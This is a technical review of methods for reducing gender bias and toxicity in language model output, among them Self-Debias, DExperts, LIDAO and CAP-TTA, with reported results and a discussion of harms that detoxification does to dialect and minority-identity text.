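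The best evidence on whether the biographies still resemble real language is a page of random samples from tests that combined the gender target with a required profession. Most read like ordinary Wikipedia openings. One describes "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then refers to the person as "he". Among eleven scientists, the same German philosopher appears twice. A few samples can't show how common such faults are, or whether the original model had them too.

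### More women, described as before

If two texts x and y are both about women, the correction multiplies both by the same factor, so

p(x) / p(y) = a(x) / a(y)

The formula changes how often women appear but not how the model describes them, which helps keep the language natural. Unlike projection, it guarantees that any biography of a woman from p is one the original model could have written, with the same grammar, topics and style, and it doesn't push the model toward odd sentences that belong to neither gender.

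The correction increases the share of biographies that are about women, but it doesn't remove stereotypes from them. Suppose that 30% of the original biographies of women mention a spouse, compared with 10% of the others. The correction keeps both percentages, but because more of the biographies are now about women, the number of women introduced with a spouse rises from 22 to 150 in every 1,000 biographies. A reader would therefore see many more examples of the stereotype.

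Equal shares overall also don't mean equal shares in each profession. The formula multiplies the odds of a woman by 12.5 in every profession:

| Profession | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Footballers (invented) | 2% | 20% |
| Scientists (measured) | 8% | 51% |
| Singers (invented) | 40% | 89% |

The order of the professions, from most male to most female, can't change. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in recent chat models, which over-represent women but still rank professions in much the same order as human stereotypes.

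A developer can add more features, such as one that equals 1 when a text is about a woman and mentions a spouse. Setting its target at 5% of all biographies would lower the share of women's biographies that mention a spouse to 10%. So the framework can correct descriptions, but only those that someone has thought of and a program can detect. HEIMAT, the method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, by contrast, changes what the model writes after mentioning a woman, without setting how often it mentions one.

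All this holds for p, but the trained model only approximates p. Its descriptions of women may have changed in ways that the experiments didn't measure.

### Writing several drafts and keeping some

A program can also reach the target by discarding some of the model's drafts. For the gender target, this requires no training. The original model writes biographies, and the program keeps every one about a woman and a random 8% of the rest. It keeps about one draft in seven, and the kept biographies follow p exactly.

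This becomes expensive when the wanted texts are rare. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, therefore take drafts from a model that training has already moved toward p. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, accepts a draft x with probability

min(1, P(x) / (β × q(x)))

where P(x) is a(x) × exp(λ × φ(x)) before rescaling, q(x) is the probability under the model that writes the drafts, and β is a setting. Ordinary rejection sampling is exact but needs a β so large that the fraction never exceeds 1, and for a trained model nobody may know such a value. The new method allows any β. A larger one gives more accurate results and rejects more drafts, and the program can estimate the remaining error.

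In one test, all the generated biographies had to be about scientists, and half had to be about women. The trained model alone produced 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women. Keeping one draft in ten gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women, and keeping one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%. At one in ten, 27% of the total probability was still on the wrong texts, so a sampler can come close to its targets without closely matching the distribution that meets them with the smallest change to the model.

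The strictest setting looks hard to justify, because a simple filter could do the same job. Scientists made up 1.8% of the original model's biographies, and female scientists 0.14%. A program that kept only the female scientists and one in twelve of the male ones would meet both targets exactly and accept about one draft in 360. The trained model is more useful at an acceptance rate of one in ten, where it saves a great deal of computing with a modest error. Either way, the user has to wait for finished drafts, which suits a batch of biographies better than a live conversation.

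For a gender target, one can also sample from p by tossing a coin to choose the gender, then generating what the original model would have written about a person of that gender. Jiang and colleagues' steering tokens follow this two-step plan, and the gender balance partly carried over to new occupations. When the tokens were trained on British occupations and tested on American ones, the average error against equal shares was 0.05 to 0.06 for two Qwen models and 0.12 to 0.13 for two Llama models. However, the second step trains on prepared responses, so it doesn't guarantee that the text for each gender stays the same as the original model's.

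### Breaking the link between gender and tone

In *LIDAO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a model biased if the tone of a text depends on the gender of the people in it. They measure this dependence with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Earlier methods could reach zero by making all text positive or by removing gender from it. Liu and colleagues prove that neither is necessary, because it is enough that each new token carries information about the tone or about the gender, but not both.

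As the model writes, each token can change the probability that the text will be negative and the probability that it will be about a woman. Only tokens that change both probabilities can create a link between them. The token "woman" can therefore change the second probability without linking the two, provided that the text that follows isn't more negative when it is about women.

LIDAO estimates both kinds of information at each step. One version puts them on a common scale and reduces whichever is smaller, and the other reduces their product. The program makes a temporary update to the model before every token, but limits how much each update has to remove. It then blends the old and new predictions and restores the original model.

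The researchers generated continuations of up to 20 tokens from 175 pairs of prompts chosen to provoke toxic and biased text. The table compares LIDAO with UDDIA, a similar method that reduces both kinds of information at every step. The sentiment gap is the difference between the average sentiment scores of texts about men and texts about women, multiplied by 100. Another model again scores the output to give its perplexity.

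| Model | Method | Sentiment gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 4.41 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | UDDIA | 2.77 | 32.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | LIDAO | 0.32 | 27.5 |
| OPT, 7 billion parameters | None | 0.98 | 23.6 |
| OPT, 7 billion parameters | UDDIA | 5.40 | 62.8 |
| OPT, 7 billion parameters | LIDAO | 0.03 | 40.2 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | None | 6.39 | 27.4 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | UDDIA | 4.54 | 29.0 |
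| Falcon 7B Instruct | LIDAO | 2.96 | 30.9 |

LIDAO beat UDDIA on bias for all three models and on perplexity for two, which supports the idea that removing both links is excessive. It still raised perplexity by 13% to 70% over the unmodified models. For OPT, a 70% rise is a lot to accept for closing a gap of less than one point. The theorem guarantees zero bias only if the program measures the information exactly, and Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to their approximations.

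The results also depend on which text is used to identify gender. LIDAO reduced bias in eight of nine combinations of model and measure when the researchers used only the continuation, but in only three when they included the prompt. If a prompt mentions a woman and the continuation insults her without indicating her gender, LIDAO has nothing to act on. An extended version, eLIDAO, encourages the model to name the person's gender again, and it reduced bias in six of the nine. This may improve the bias scores more than the writing, since writers often have no reason to repeat someone's gender.

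Two annotators compared LIDAO's text with UDDIA's for fluency and friendliness and found little difference. For each of the three models, they preferred LIDAO's in two more pairs than UDDIA's, out of about 70. They didn't compare either with the unmodified model's text.

### Correcting only above a threshold

Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, also use the minimum-change formula, but replace the gender feature with a bias score between 0 and 1. They give the score a negative sign, so biased texts become less probable. They can't sample from the resulting distribution directly either, so their program, CAP-TTA, checks a story after every 128 tokens. If the average score from three toxicity classifiers exceeds a threshold, CAP-TTA briefly trains a small add-on to the model on text it classifies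 as safe, then continues the story.

On 300 toxic prompts, CAP-TTA updated the model, Qwen3-4B, after about a quarter of the segments. The average bias score fell from 0.452 to 0.443, and perplexity improved slightly, from 13.5 to 13.1. Updating after every segment gave a bias score of 0.456, no better than leaving the model unchanged. Updating less often therefore did no harm, but the reduction in bias was small. In a human evaluation of 20 prompts, most annotators judged three of the original model's stories biased, compared with two of CAP-TTA's.

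Shen and colleagues also ask how a perfectly unbiased model could write a biased character, as human novelists often do. Correcting the model only when bias crosses a threshold leaves more room for such characters than correcting it constantly. But the classifiers score only the text, so a bigot's dialogue could trigger an update just as easily as the narrator's prejudice.

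## Self-debiasing with the model's own biased predictions

CAP-TTA needs outside classifiers to detect biased text, and the projection methods need word lists or example sentences. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, proposed using the language model itself instead. Web text contains a lot of abuse, so a model trained on it can predict what an abusive writer would say next. Their method, Self-Debias, lowers the probability of the words this prediction favours.

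"Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing" first tests whether models can recognise abuse when asked. After a text such as "I'm going to hunt you down!", it adds the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". An answer counts as correct if it agrees with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In a small earlier sample, Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings. Across six attributes, including threats and profanity, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than guessing, while GPT-2 XL was correct 72.7% of the time and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, 87.3%.

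### Comparing two predictions

At each step, the model predicts the next token twice. The first prediction follows the text so far. For the second, the program puts a sentence in front of the text that encourages the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat:". It then compares the two probabilities of each token v:

Δ(v) = P(v) − P_biased(v)

A negative Δ(v) means that the added sentence has made the token v more likely. The program multiplies the probability P(v) of each such token by exp(λ × Δ(v)), where the user chooses the strength λ. It leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

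Suppose λ is 50 and the added sentence raises a token's probability from 0.04 to 0.10. Then Δ is −0.06, and the program multiplies the token's probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05. A token that rises from 0.0004 to 0.001 also becomes 2.5 times as likely, but its Δ is only −0.0006, so the program multiplies its probability by about 0.97. The method therefore mainly affects likely tokens.

This is a weakness when a model has many rare insults to choose from. If 50 insults each rise from 0.0004 to 0.001, their combined probability falls only from 2% to 1.94%, while a single insult that rises from 0.02 to 0.05 falls from 2% to 0.45%. If the program also cuts some common words, the rescaling can leave the rare insults more likely than before. Schick and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences and seldom picks rare tokens, so their experiments were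 unlikely to reveal this problem, though random sampling might.

A simpler rule would set the probability of every token with a negative Δ to zero. The team avoided this because one such token in a test text would make the perplexity infinite. Even the exponential sometimes rounded to zero in computer arithmetic, so in the experiments they never let a token's weight fall below 1% of its original value. Setting probabilities to zero would also have harmed the language by ruling out inoffensive tokens. The probabilities in each prediction add up to one, so unless the added sentence changes nothing, it makes some tokens likelier, and the method penalises those tokens whether or not they are offensive.

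Self-Debias also has no target distribution, so nothing in its formula stops the adjustment when "she" and "he" are equally likely. In the nurse example, "she" starts at 0.60, "he" at 0.15 and all other tokens at a combined 0.25. Suppose a sentence announcing discrimination by gender raises "she" to 0.70 and makes no other token more likely. With λ = 10, the method lowers "she" to 0.36 and raises "he" to 0.24, which is closer to equality. With λ = 50, "she" falls to 0.01 and "he" rises to 0.37.

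Schick and colleagues point out two problems with simply asking the model for unbiased text. Models of the time handled negation poorly, and the request itself changes the subject. A reader who sees "The following text is not racist" expects a text related to racism, so "the sun is shining" becomes an unlikely continuation. Self-Debias leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two unpenalised tokens unchanged. It can also work against several attributes at once by using the lowest Δ for each token, though every extra description requires another run of the model at every step.

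### Results on toxic prompts and stereotypes

The main experiment used 1,225 sentence openings from the web, the subset of RealToxicityPrompts that leads many models to write highly toxic text. GPT-2 XL continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and Perspective scored the result on six attributes. The table gives the average share of texts Perspective flagged and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

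| Method | Flagged by Perspective | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-Debias, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Further training on inoffensive text | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Ban on 403 words | 27.2% | not measured |

At λ = 10, the method removed about a quarter of the flagged text with almost no increase in perplexity. At λ = 100, it removed more than half, but perplexity rose by 22%, or 0.20 nats per token. Wikipedia articles contain little abuse, so most of that increase must come from ordinary words, and Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often suppresses harmless words too aggressively. Even so, it raised GPT-2's perplexity the least of the five methods that Meade and colleagues compared.

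Crowdworkers who judged continuations of 100 prompts found no loss of fluency or coherence at λ = 100. The share they rated as fluent English rose from 83.3% to 87.0%, and the share they rated coherent rose from 86.3% to 91.0%, while the share they called toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7%. Gains this small in fluency and coherence could be chance. They could also be real, because GPT-2 often gets stuck repeating itself, and penalising its most likely words may break the loop. In one example, the original model repeated the same slur until it ran out of tokens. The raters saw only 20 tokens at a time, all following offensive prompts, so their ratings don't cover longer or more ordinary text.

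The team measured stereotyping with CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50% is ideal, and described each type of bias separately. With λ = 50, BERT-base's score fell from 60.5% to 56.8% and RoBERTa-large's from 65.5% to 58.8%. RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity, the version of perplexity used for masked models, rose from 8.6 to 9.7. With λ = 10, it rose only to 8.8 and RoBERTa's bias score still fell to 61.7%, so here too the gentlest setting reduced bias the most relative to the rise in perplexity.

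Scores for sexual orientation got worse on all three models tested, rising from 67.9% to 77.4% on BERT-base. The researchers suggest that the prompt's description of this bias doesn't suit the test. In one pair, the first sentence calls gay men untrustworthy and the second says the same of straight men. Both discriminate by sexual orientation, so a prompt describing such discrimination may raise the probability of either sentence.

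### Reversed and meaningless descriptions

Schick and colleagues found that full descriptions worked better than keywords such as "rude" and "violent", and took this as a sign that the model responds to what the description means. But they didn't test a meaningless description for comparison. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) added that test.

They ran Self-Debias on GPT-2 Large with about 1,200 prompts of the same kind and changed only the descriptions. "Rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" became "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", and "a threat" became "help". If the method works as intended, this should penalise polite words and make the output more toxic. They also tried random strings of letters and a single space. The table shows the average share of texts that Perspective flagged, which was 22.2% without Self-Debias.

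| Description | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Reversed | 18.7% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 20.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| A space | 22.7% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Warning the model about polite language also made its output less toxic. At λ = 100, these reversed descriptions achieved 74% of the reduction that the original descriptions achieved, and random letters achieved 51%. Morabito and colleagues therefore judged that Self-Debias failed the reversal test, but it passed their test of whether the description matters at all, because the original wording worked best.

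The formula may explain the effect of random letters. Any added text shifts the predictions, and the method penalizes tokens whose probability rises without boosting those whose probability falls. The cuts are largest for likely tokens, which are often abusive after a prompt chosen to provoke abuse. Using six descriptions at once adds to this, since a token loses probability if any one of them happens to raise it. On this account, Self-Debias works partly by pushing the model away from its most likely token, abusive or not.

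The researchers also tried 1,200 randomly chosen prompts. They write that Self-Debias passed this part of the protocol, but they mark it as a failure in their summary table. The unmodified model produced only about seven toxic continuations, which is too few to show which result is correct.

Schick and colleagues could reasonably reply that GPT-2 may be too weak to tell a promise of politeness from a promise of rudeness, in which case a better model would fix the problem. Morabito and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Their rival method, Instructive Debiasing, just tells the model to "be positive, polite, respectful" and so on. On GPT-2 Large, this instruction raised the flagged share from 22.2% to 27.3%. On GPT-3, it lowered the share from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the reversed instruction raised it to 32.6%. Morabito and colleagues couldn't run Self-Debias on GPT-3 because OpenAI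 didn't release its full probabilities, so their main comparison is between Self-Debias on GPT-2 and Instructive Debiasing on GPT-3.

The results at lower strength also support the defence. At λ = 10, random letters achieved only 22% of the original reduction, so the prompt's meaning matters more at the setting that also harms perplexity least. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024), which contrasts normal predictions with those from a harmful prompt in chat models, reports a similar pattern. Leaving out the system prompt in the second prediction helped in some cases, but prompts designed to bring out harmful answers helped consistently.

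A user who only wants less abuse may not care why the method works. The reason matters more to users who want to set their own policy, which Schick and colleagues claim the method allows. Their example is a crime writer who wants to allow violence but avoid other unwanted content. If a large part of the effect doesn't depend on the description, leaving "violent" off the list won't fully protect the violent scenes. In Morabito and colleagues' test at λ = 100, random letters cut the share of texts containing threats from 5.8% to 3.8%, even though the letters didn't describe threats.

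### When the classifier changes

Perspective was updated while Morabito and colleagues were working. They ran one test before and after the update, with the same prompts, descriptions and λ = 10, and the average flagged share fell from 28.6% to 16.2%. That 12.4-point drop is about as large as the one Self-Debias achieved at full strength in the table above. The toxicity score hardly changed, from 39.5% to 39.4%, but severe toxicity fell from 36.5% to 5.1%.

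Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in a public toxicity ranking of 37 models, although its text had not changed. For UDDIA, the method LIDAO was compared with, the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication.

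Comparisons within one study, scored at one time, are much more reliable. Schick and colleagues reported reductions of 27%, 47% and 55% at the three strengths. Morabito and colleagues, using a smaller GPT-2 after the update, measured 27%, 50% and 56%. The relative effect of Self-Debias was therefore nearly the same in both papers, although their absolute figures can't be compared.

Further replications will need another classifier, because Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they warn that nobody will be able to recover or verify its scores after the shutdown. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can use to see how the classifier behaved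 but not to score new output.

### Newer models

If GPT-2's weak understanding were the main problem, Self-Debias should do better on stronger models. Xu and colleagues tested it in 2025 as a comparison for BiasEdit, on models that included three from 2024. These are the StereoSet results for gender:

| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 60.3 | 93.4 → 89.9 |
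| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 65.7 | 94.6 → 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 61.8 | 93.6 → 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 65.5 | 95.8 → 55.8 |

Guessing would give a language modelling score of 50, so the newer models could barely tell a sensible sentence from a meaningless one. The formula may contribute, because it can reduce probable tokens far more than improbable ones. If the team kept the original limit, a sensible word such as "soft" can lose up to 99% of its weight, while "fish" is too improbable in that position to lose much. The setup may also be at fault, since Llama 3's score fell by 40.0 points when the target was gender but by only 2.5 when it was race, and in the original template only the name of the bias differs. Perplexity and samples of generated text would help show whether the models were really so badly damaged, but Xu and colleagues report neither for Self-Debias.

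The CrowS-Pairs results overshoot, as expected from the nurse example. Mistral's gender score fell from 65.6% to 41.7%, and its race and religion scores also ended at 42% or below.

*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chat models can recognize bias by asking them yes-or-no questions about items from BBQ, a question-answering test. Llama 2 7B Chat was good at identifying biased answers, but it also labeled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. The team suspects that such models react to sensitive keywords. This is a less serious problem for Self-Debias than it may seem, because the method never uses the yes-or-no answer. A model that answers "yes" every time could still assign insults a higher probability after a sentence that announces them.

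Asking newer models to correct themselves has given mixed results. *Self-Debias* (2026), a different method with the same name, trains a model to revise its own biased reasoning. Before that training, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points on average across the paper's benchmarks when prompted to self-correct. In *BiasFreeBench*, however, prompting the model to reflect on its first answer beat a simpler one-step prompt by 30 points for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Both studies put the request in the prompt, the direct approach that Schick and colleagues rejected for GPT-2, so neither shows how the Schick formula would perform on the same models.

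## Steering word choice with expert models, and the cost to dialects and minority groups

Self-Debias prompts a large model to predict what an abusive writer would say next. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) instead gets this information from two smaller models, an expert trained on wanted text, such as inoffensive comments, and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text, such as insults. It uses the difference between their predictions to correct those of a larger model, without changing the larger model's weights.

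### How the small models change each probability

At each step, all three models read the text so far and compute a logit for every token v. The program combines them:

z_new(v) = z(v) + α × (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v))

Here z comes from the large model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. Because the softmax turns added logits into multiplied probabilities, this is the same as

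P_new(v) ∝ P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The correction depends on a ratio, so it can cut a rare insult as sharply as a common one, which Self-Debias can't do.

The same ratio can also suppress harmless dialect. In an invented example, the large model reads "Don't worry, I" and gives "ain't", a word common in African-American English (AAE), a probability of 0.10 and all other tokens a combined 0.90. Suppose "ain't" is rarer in the wanted comments than in the unwanted ones, so the expert gives it 0.02 and the anti-expert 0.06. The ratio is one third, and with α = 2 the program multiplies the probability of "ain't" by one ninth. The other tokens have a combined ratio of 0.98/0.94, so the program multiplies their combined probability by the square of that, about 1.09. After rescaling, "ain't" has a probability of 0.011, even though "Don't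 worry, I ain't mad" is harmless. A harmless sentence with three such words would become about 700 times less likely.

The loss rises by 2.19 nats for people who write "ain't" at this point and falls by 0.09 nats for everyone else, whose words have become slightly more likely. Average perplexity therefore improves if fewer than about 4% of the test sentences use "ain't" here.

Bayes' rule explains why the labels on the training text matter so much. If both small models predicted their training comments perfectly, then

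P⁺(v) / P⁻(v) = odds(wanted | text so far and v) / odds(wanted | text so far)

The method penalises a word according to how much it raises the odds that a comment carries the unwanted label, whether or not the label is fair.

Liu and colleagues trained the small models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters called toxic to train the anti-expert, and 1.4 million that no rater called toxic to train the expert. Before applying the correction, the program discarded the large model's least likely tokens, so the small models couldn't bring back the rare and irrelevant words that had been a problem with projection.

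GPT-2 Large then continued 10,000 harmless openings from the web 25 times each. Without correction, 52.0% of the openings led to at least one continuation that Perspective rated toxic. With α = 2, this fell to 12.8%, while the perplexity of the output under a larger GPT-2 rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Crowdworkers found the corrected text as fluent as the original. When the expert alone wrote the text, the toxicity figure was 46.4%, so most of the reduction comes from the contrast with the anti-expert. The method also reduced toxicity in a GPT-3 model, for which the researchers could see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. *UniDetox* (2025) reports more varied results on later models.

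Liu and colleagues warned that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by racial minorities and in text that mentions minorities. Their main tests didn't measure whether the correction made such text less likely.

### Harmless tweets that detoxified models predict badly

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made that measurement for four other methods, using GPT-2 Medium and the same collection of comments:

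- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, then adjusts those states during decoding to lower the predicted toxicity.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the comments, which makes it the closest relative of the expert method.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

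The team measured perplexity on AAE tweets and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English (WAE), their term for the variety associated with white Americans. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective had rated all of these tweets non-toxic. The team used a further set of toxic WAE tweets to check that the methods worked. Filtering acts only on finished text, so it doesn't change perplexity and isn't in the table. Figures in brackets are increases over GPT-2.

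| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 70 | 222 (×3.2) | 160 (×2.3) | 202 (×2.9) |
| Non-toxic, WAE | 62 | 156 (×2.5) | 133 (×2.1) | 95 (×1.5) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×2.2) | 328 (×1.7) |
| Non-toxic, identity terms | 129 | 425 (×3.3) | 555 (×4.3) | 384 (×3.0) |

The worst result is in the bottom row. All three methods raised perplexity by a larger factor on harmless tweets that mention minorities than on toxic tweets. PPLM raised it by a factor of 4.3 on the harmless tweets and 2.3 on the toxic ones.

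The figures for dialect are less clear. Xu and colleagues call the increase in perplexity on AAE disproportionate, and it is in absolute terms, since GeDi added 135 points on AAE and 33 on WAE. But GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on AAE, and the relative increases are close. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.2 on AAE and 2.1 on WAE. At these settings, detoxification mostly made a large existing gap somewhat larger.

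Stronger settings widen the gap between the dialects. As the team raised GeDi's strength, the ratio of AAE to WAE perplexity rose from 3.1 to 384.5. The table uses a strength of 0.3 because the recommended value, 30, made perplexity almost infinite. Raising the exponent α in the expert formula has a similar effect. In the "ain't" example, α = 2 divides the word's weight by 9, and α = 4 divides it by 81.

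The team also tested how the models continue these tweets. They gave each model the first half of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets, had it add 30 tokens, and asked crowdworkers to compare the result with GPT-2's continuation. Every method reduced toxicity, but crowdworkers rated all except DAPT less fluent than GPT-2, and more than 80% of them found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts, where crowdworkers chose GeDi's text as more relevant only half as often as on WAE prompts. GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is small, and the crowdworkers may not have known AAE well. But people who couldn't follow a prompt would tend to choose at random, which would hide such a difference more often than create it.

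Xu and colleagues blame false correlations in the toxicity data. They say crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, and words like "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in text labeled toxic because many abusive comments are aimed at minorities. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and the identity terms along with the abuse. This explanation fits the results, especially the large increase for identity terms, but the team didn't retrain the methods on corrected labels to confirm it. They acknowledge that training the methods on comments and testing them on tweets was another cause, and this mismatch could account for part of the increase in every row.

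In practice, AAE speakers may have to switch to standard English to get good results, and people may find that a system will not discuss their identity. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Losses for groups, and false alarms

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found similar effects when they removed toxic documents before training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, after discarding every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

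Filtering reduced toxicity but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, the loss rose from 2.87 to 3.14 nats per token, which is a 31% increase in perplexity. On C4, the strictly filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. But human ratings of its grammar, comprehensibility and consistency differed from those of the standard model by at most 4%.

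The damage was uneven across groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering increased the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase afterward. Detoxification can thus create a disadvantage that the original model didn't have. It also widened an existing gap between dialects. AAE tweets started with a loss of 5.53, against 4.77 for WAE tweets, and filtering increased the loss more for AAE. AAE makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents, so a filter doesn't have to remove many of them to leave the model with very few examples.

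The team also checked Perspective's scores against human judgement. They used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts and measured how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Human raters scored 100 continuations from 0 to 1 for each combination of model and dialect.

| Model | Perspective, AAE prompts | Perspective, WAE prompts | Human rating, AAE | Human rating, WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
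| Standard | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictly filtered | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's toxicity figures were higher after AAE prompts with both models, but human ratings showed no clear difference between dialects. Anyone who used these figures to decide where to detoxify further would target AAE without good reason.

False alarms from the toxicity classifier, Perspective, become more common as detoxification gets stronger. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Further training against the classifier would mainly teach the model to avoid that word.

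A small increase in loss can also hide serious bias, for the same reason that perplexity can miss gibberish. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. If a filter discarded each text about an actress with a probability of three quarters, the loss on a 100-token text about one would therefore rise by at most 0.014 nats per token. A small difference in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

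### Expert models against social bias

The formula used against insults can also be used against stereotypes, with different training text. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, applied it to bias about gender, race and religion. They corrected GPT-2 Medium with two copies of GPT-2 Small, and Llama 3.2 3B with two copies of the 1B version. They trained the anti-experts on stereotyped sentences from RedditBias, a collection drawn from Reddit, and the experts on versions with the stereotype reversed. Each set had about 500 to 1,000 sentences, and training took around five minutes.

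The last column of the table gives the Hellinger distance, multiplied by 100. This distance measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between prompts about different groups, and zero means no difference.

| Model and target | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, gender | 65.6 → 63.1 | 93.6 → 92.4 | 13.5 → 13.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium, race | 61.4 → 50.1 | 92.4 → 90.8 | 8.7 → 9.6 |
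| GPT-2 Medium, religion | 62.6 → 46.9 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 12.4 → 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, gender | 67.3 → 62.4 | 94.9 → 92.8 | 19.4 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, race | 63.9 → 51.4 | 92.2 → 88.3 | 10.0 → 28.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, religion | 62.8 → 56.1 | 92.2 → 84.9 | 10.1 → 23.6 |

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose modestly, by 5% for GPT-2 and 6% for Llama. But the team measured it only once per model and repeated the figure for all three kinds of bias, although each kind has its own pair of small models. The language modelling scores suggest that correcting for religious bias did more damage than correcting for gender bias.

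On Llama, the stereotype score for race came close to the ideal of 50, but the gap between racial groups in next-word probabilities nearly tripled. Tong and colleagues suggest that one measure captures the average case and the other the worst case. Another possible explanation is that nothing in the formula makes the predictions for two groups more similar. The expert learns different words for each group, so reversing a stereotype can replace one difference between the groups with another.

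The team also found that GPT-2 Small gave "nurse" roughly ten times the probability after a prompt about a woman who works in a hospital as after the same prompt about a man. The correction lowered the probability of "nurse" for women, as intended. Across StereoSet's gender items, however, it mostly made both sensible words, the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped, less likely. It reduced their combined probability by 0.0036 on average, about eleven times the 0.0003 by which it reduced the bias between them.

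The text meant to counter stereotypes was also questionable. One sentence reads "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". An expert model trained on this learns that women can program, but it also learns how some Reddit users talk about them.

### Less toxic, more biased?

Toxicity and bias are different properties, so reducing one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) tested both at once with 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, each paired with a version for the other gender. Their method, UDDIA, which LIDAO was compared against in its experiments, temporarily changes a small share of the model's parameters as it generates text. If the result has a high perplexity, the program starts again with a weaker correction.

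In the table, "toxic" is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and the last two columns show differences between prompts about men and prompts about women.

| Method on GPT-2 Large | Toxic | Perplexity | Perplexity gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 24.6 | 5.5 | 20.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.0% | 28.1 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
| Mixing with projected predictions | 36.0% | 87.0 | 25.1 | 35.4 |
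| PPLM | 70.9% | 35.0 | 10.5 | 27.4 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.8 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| UDDIA | 10.0% | 22.7 | 3.1 | 15.4 |

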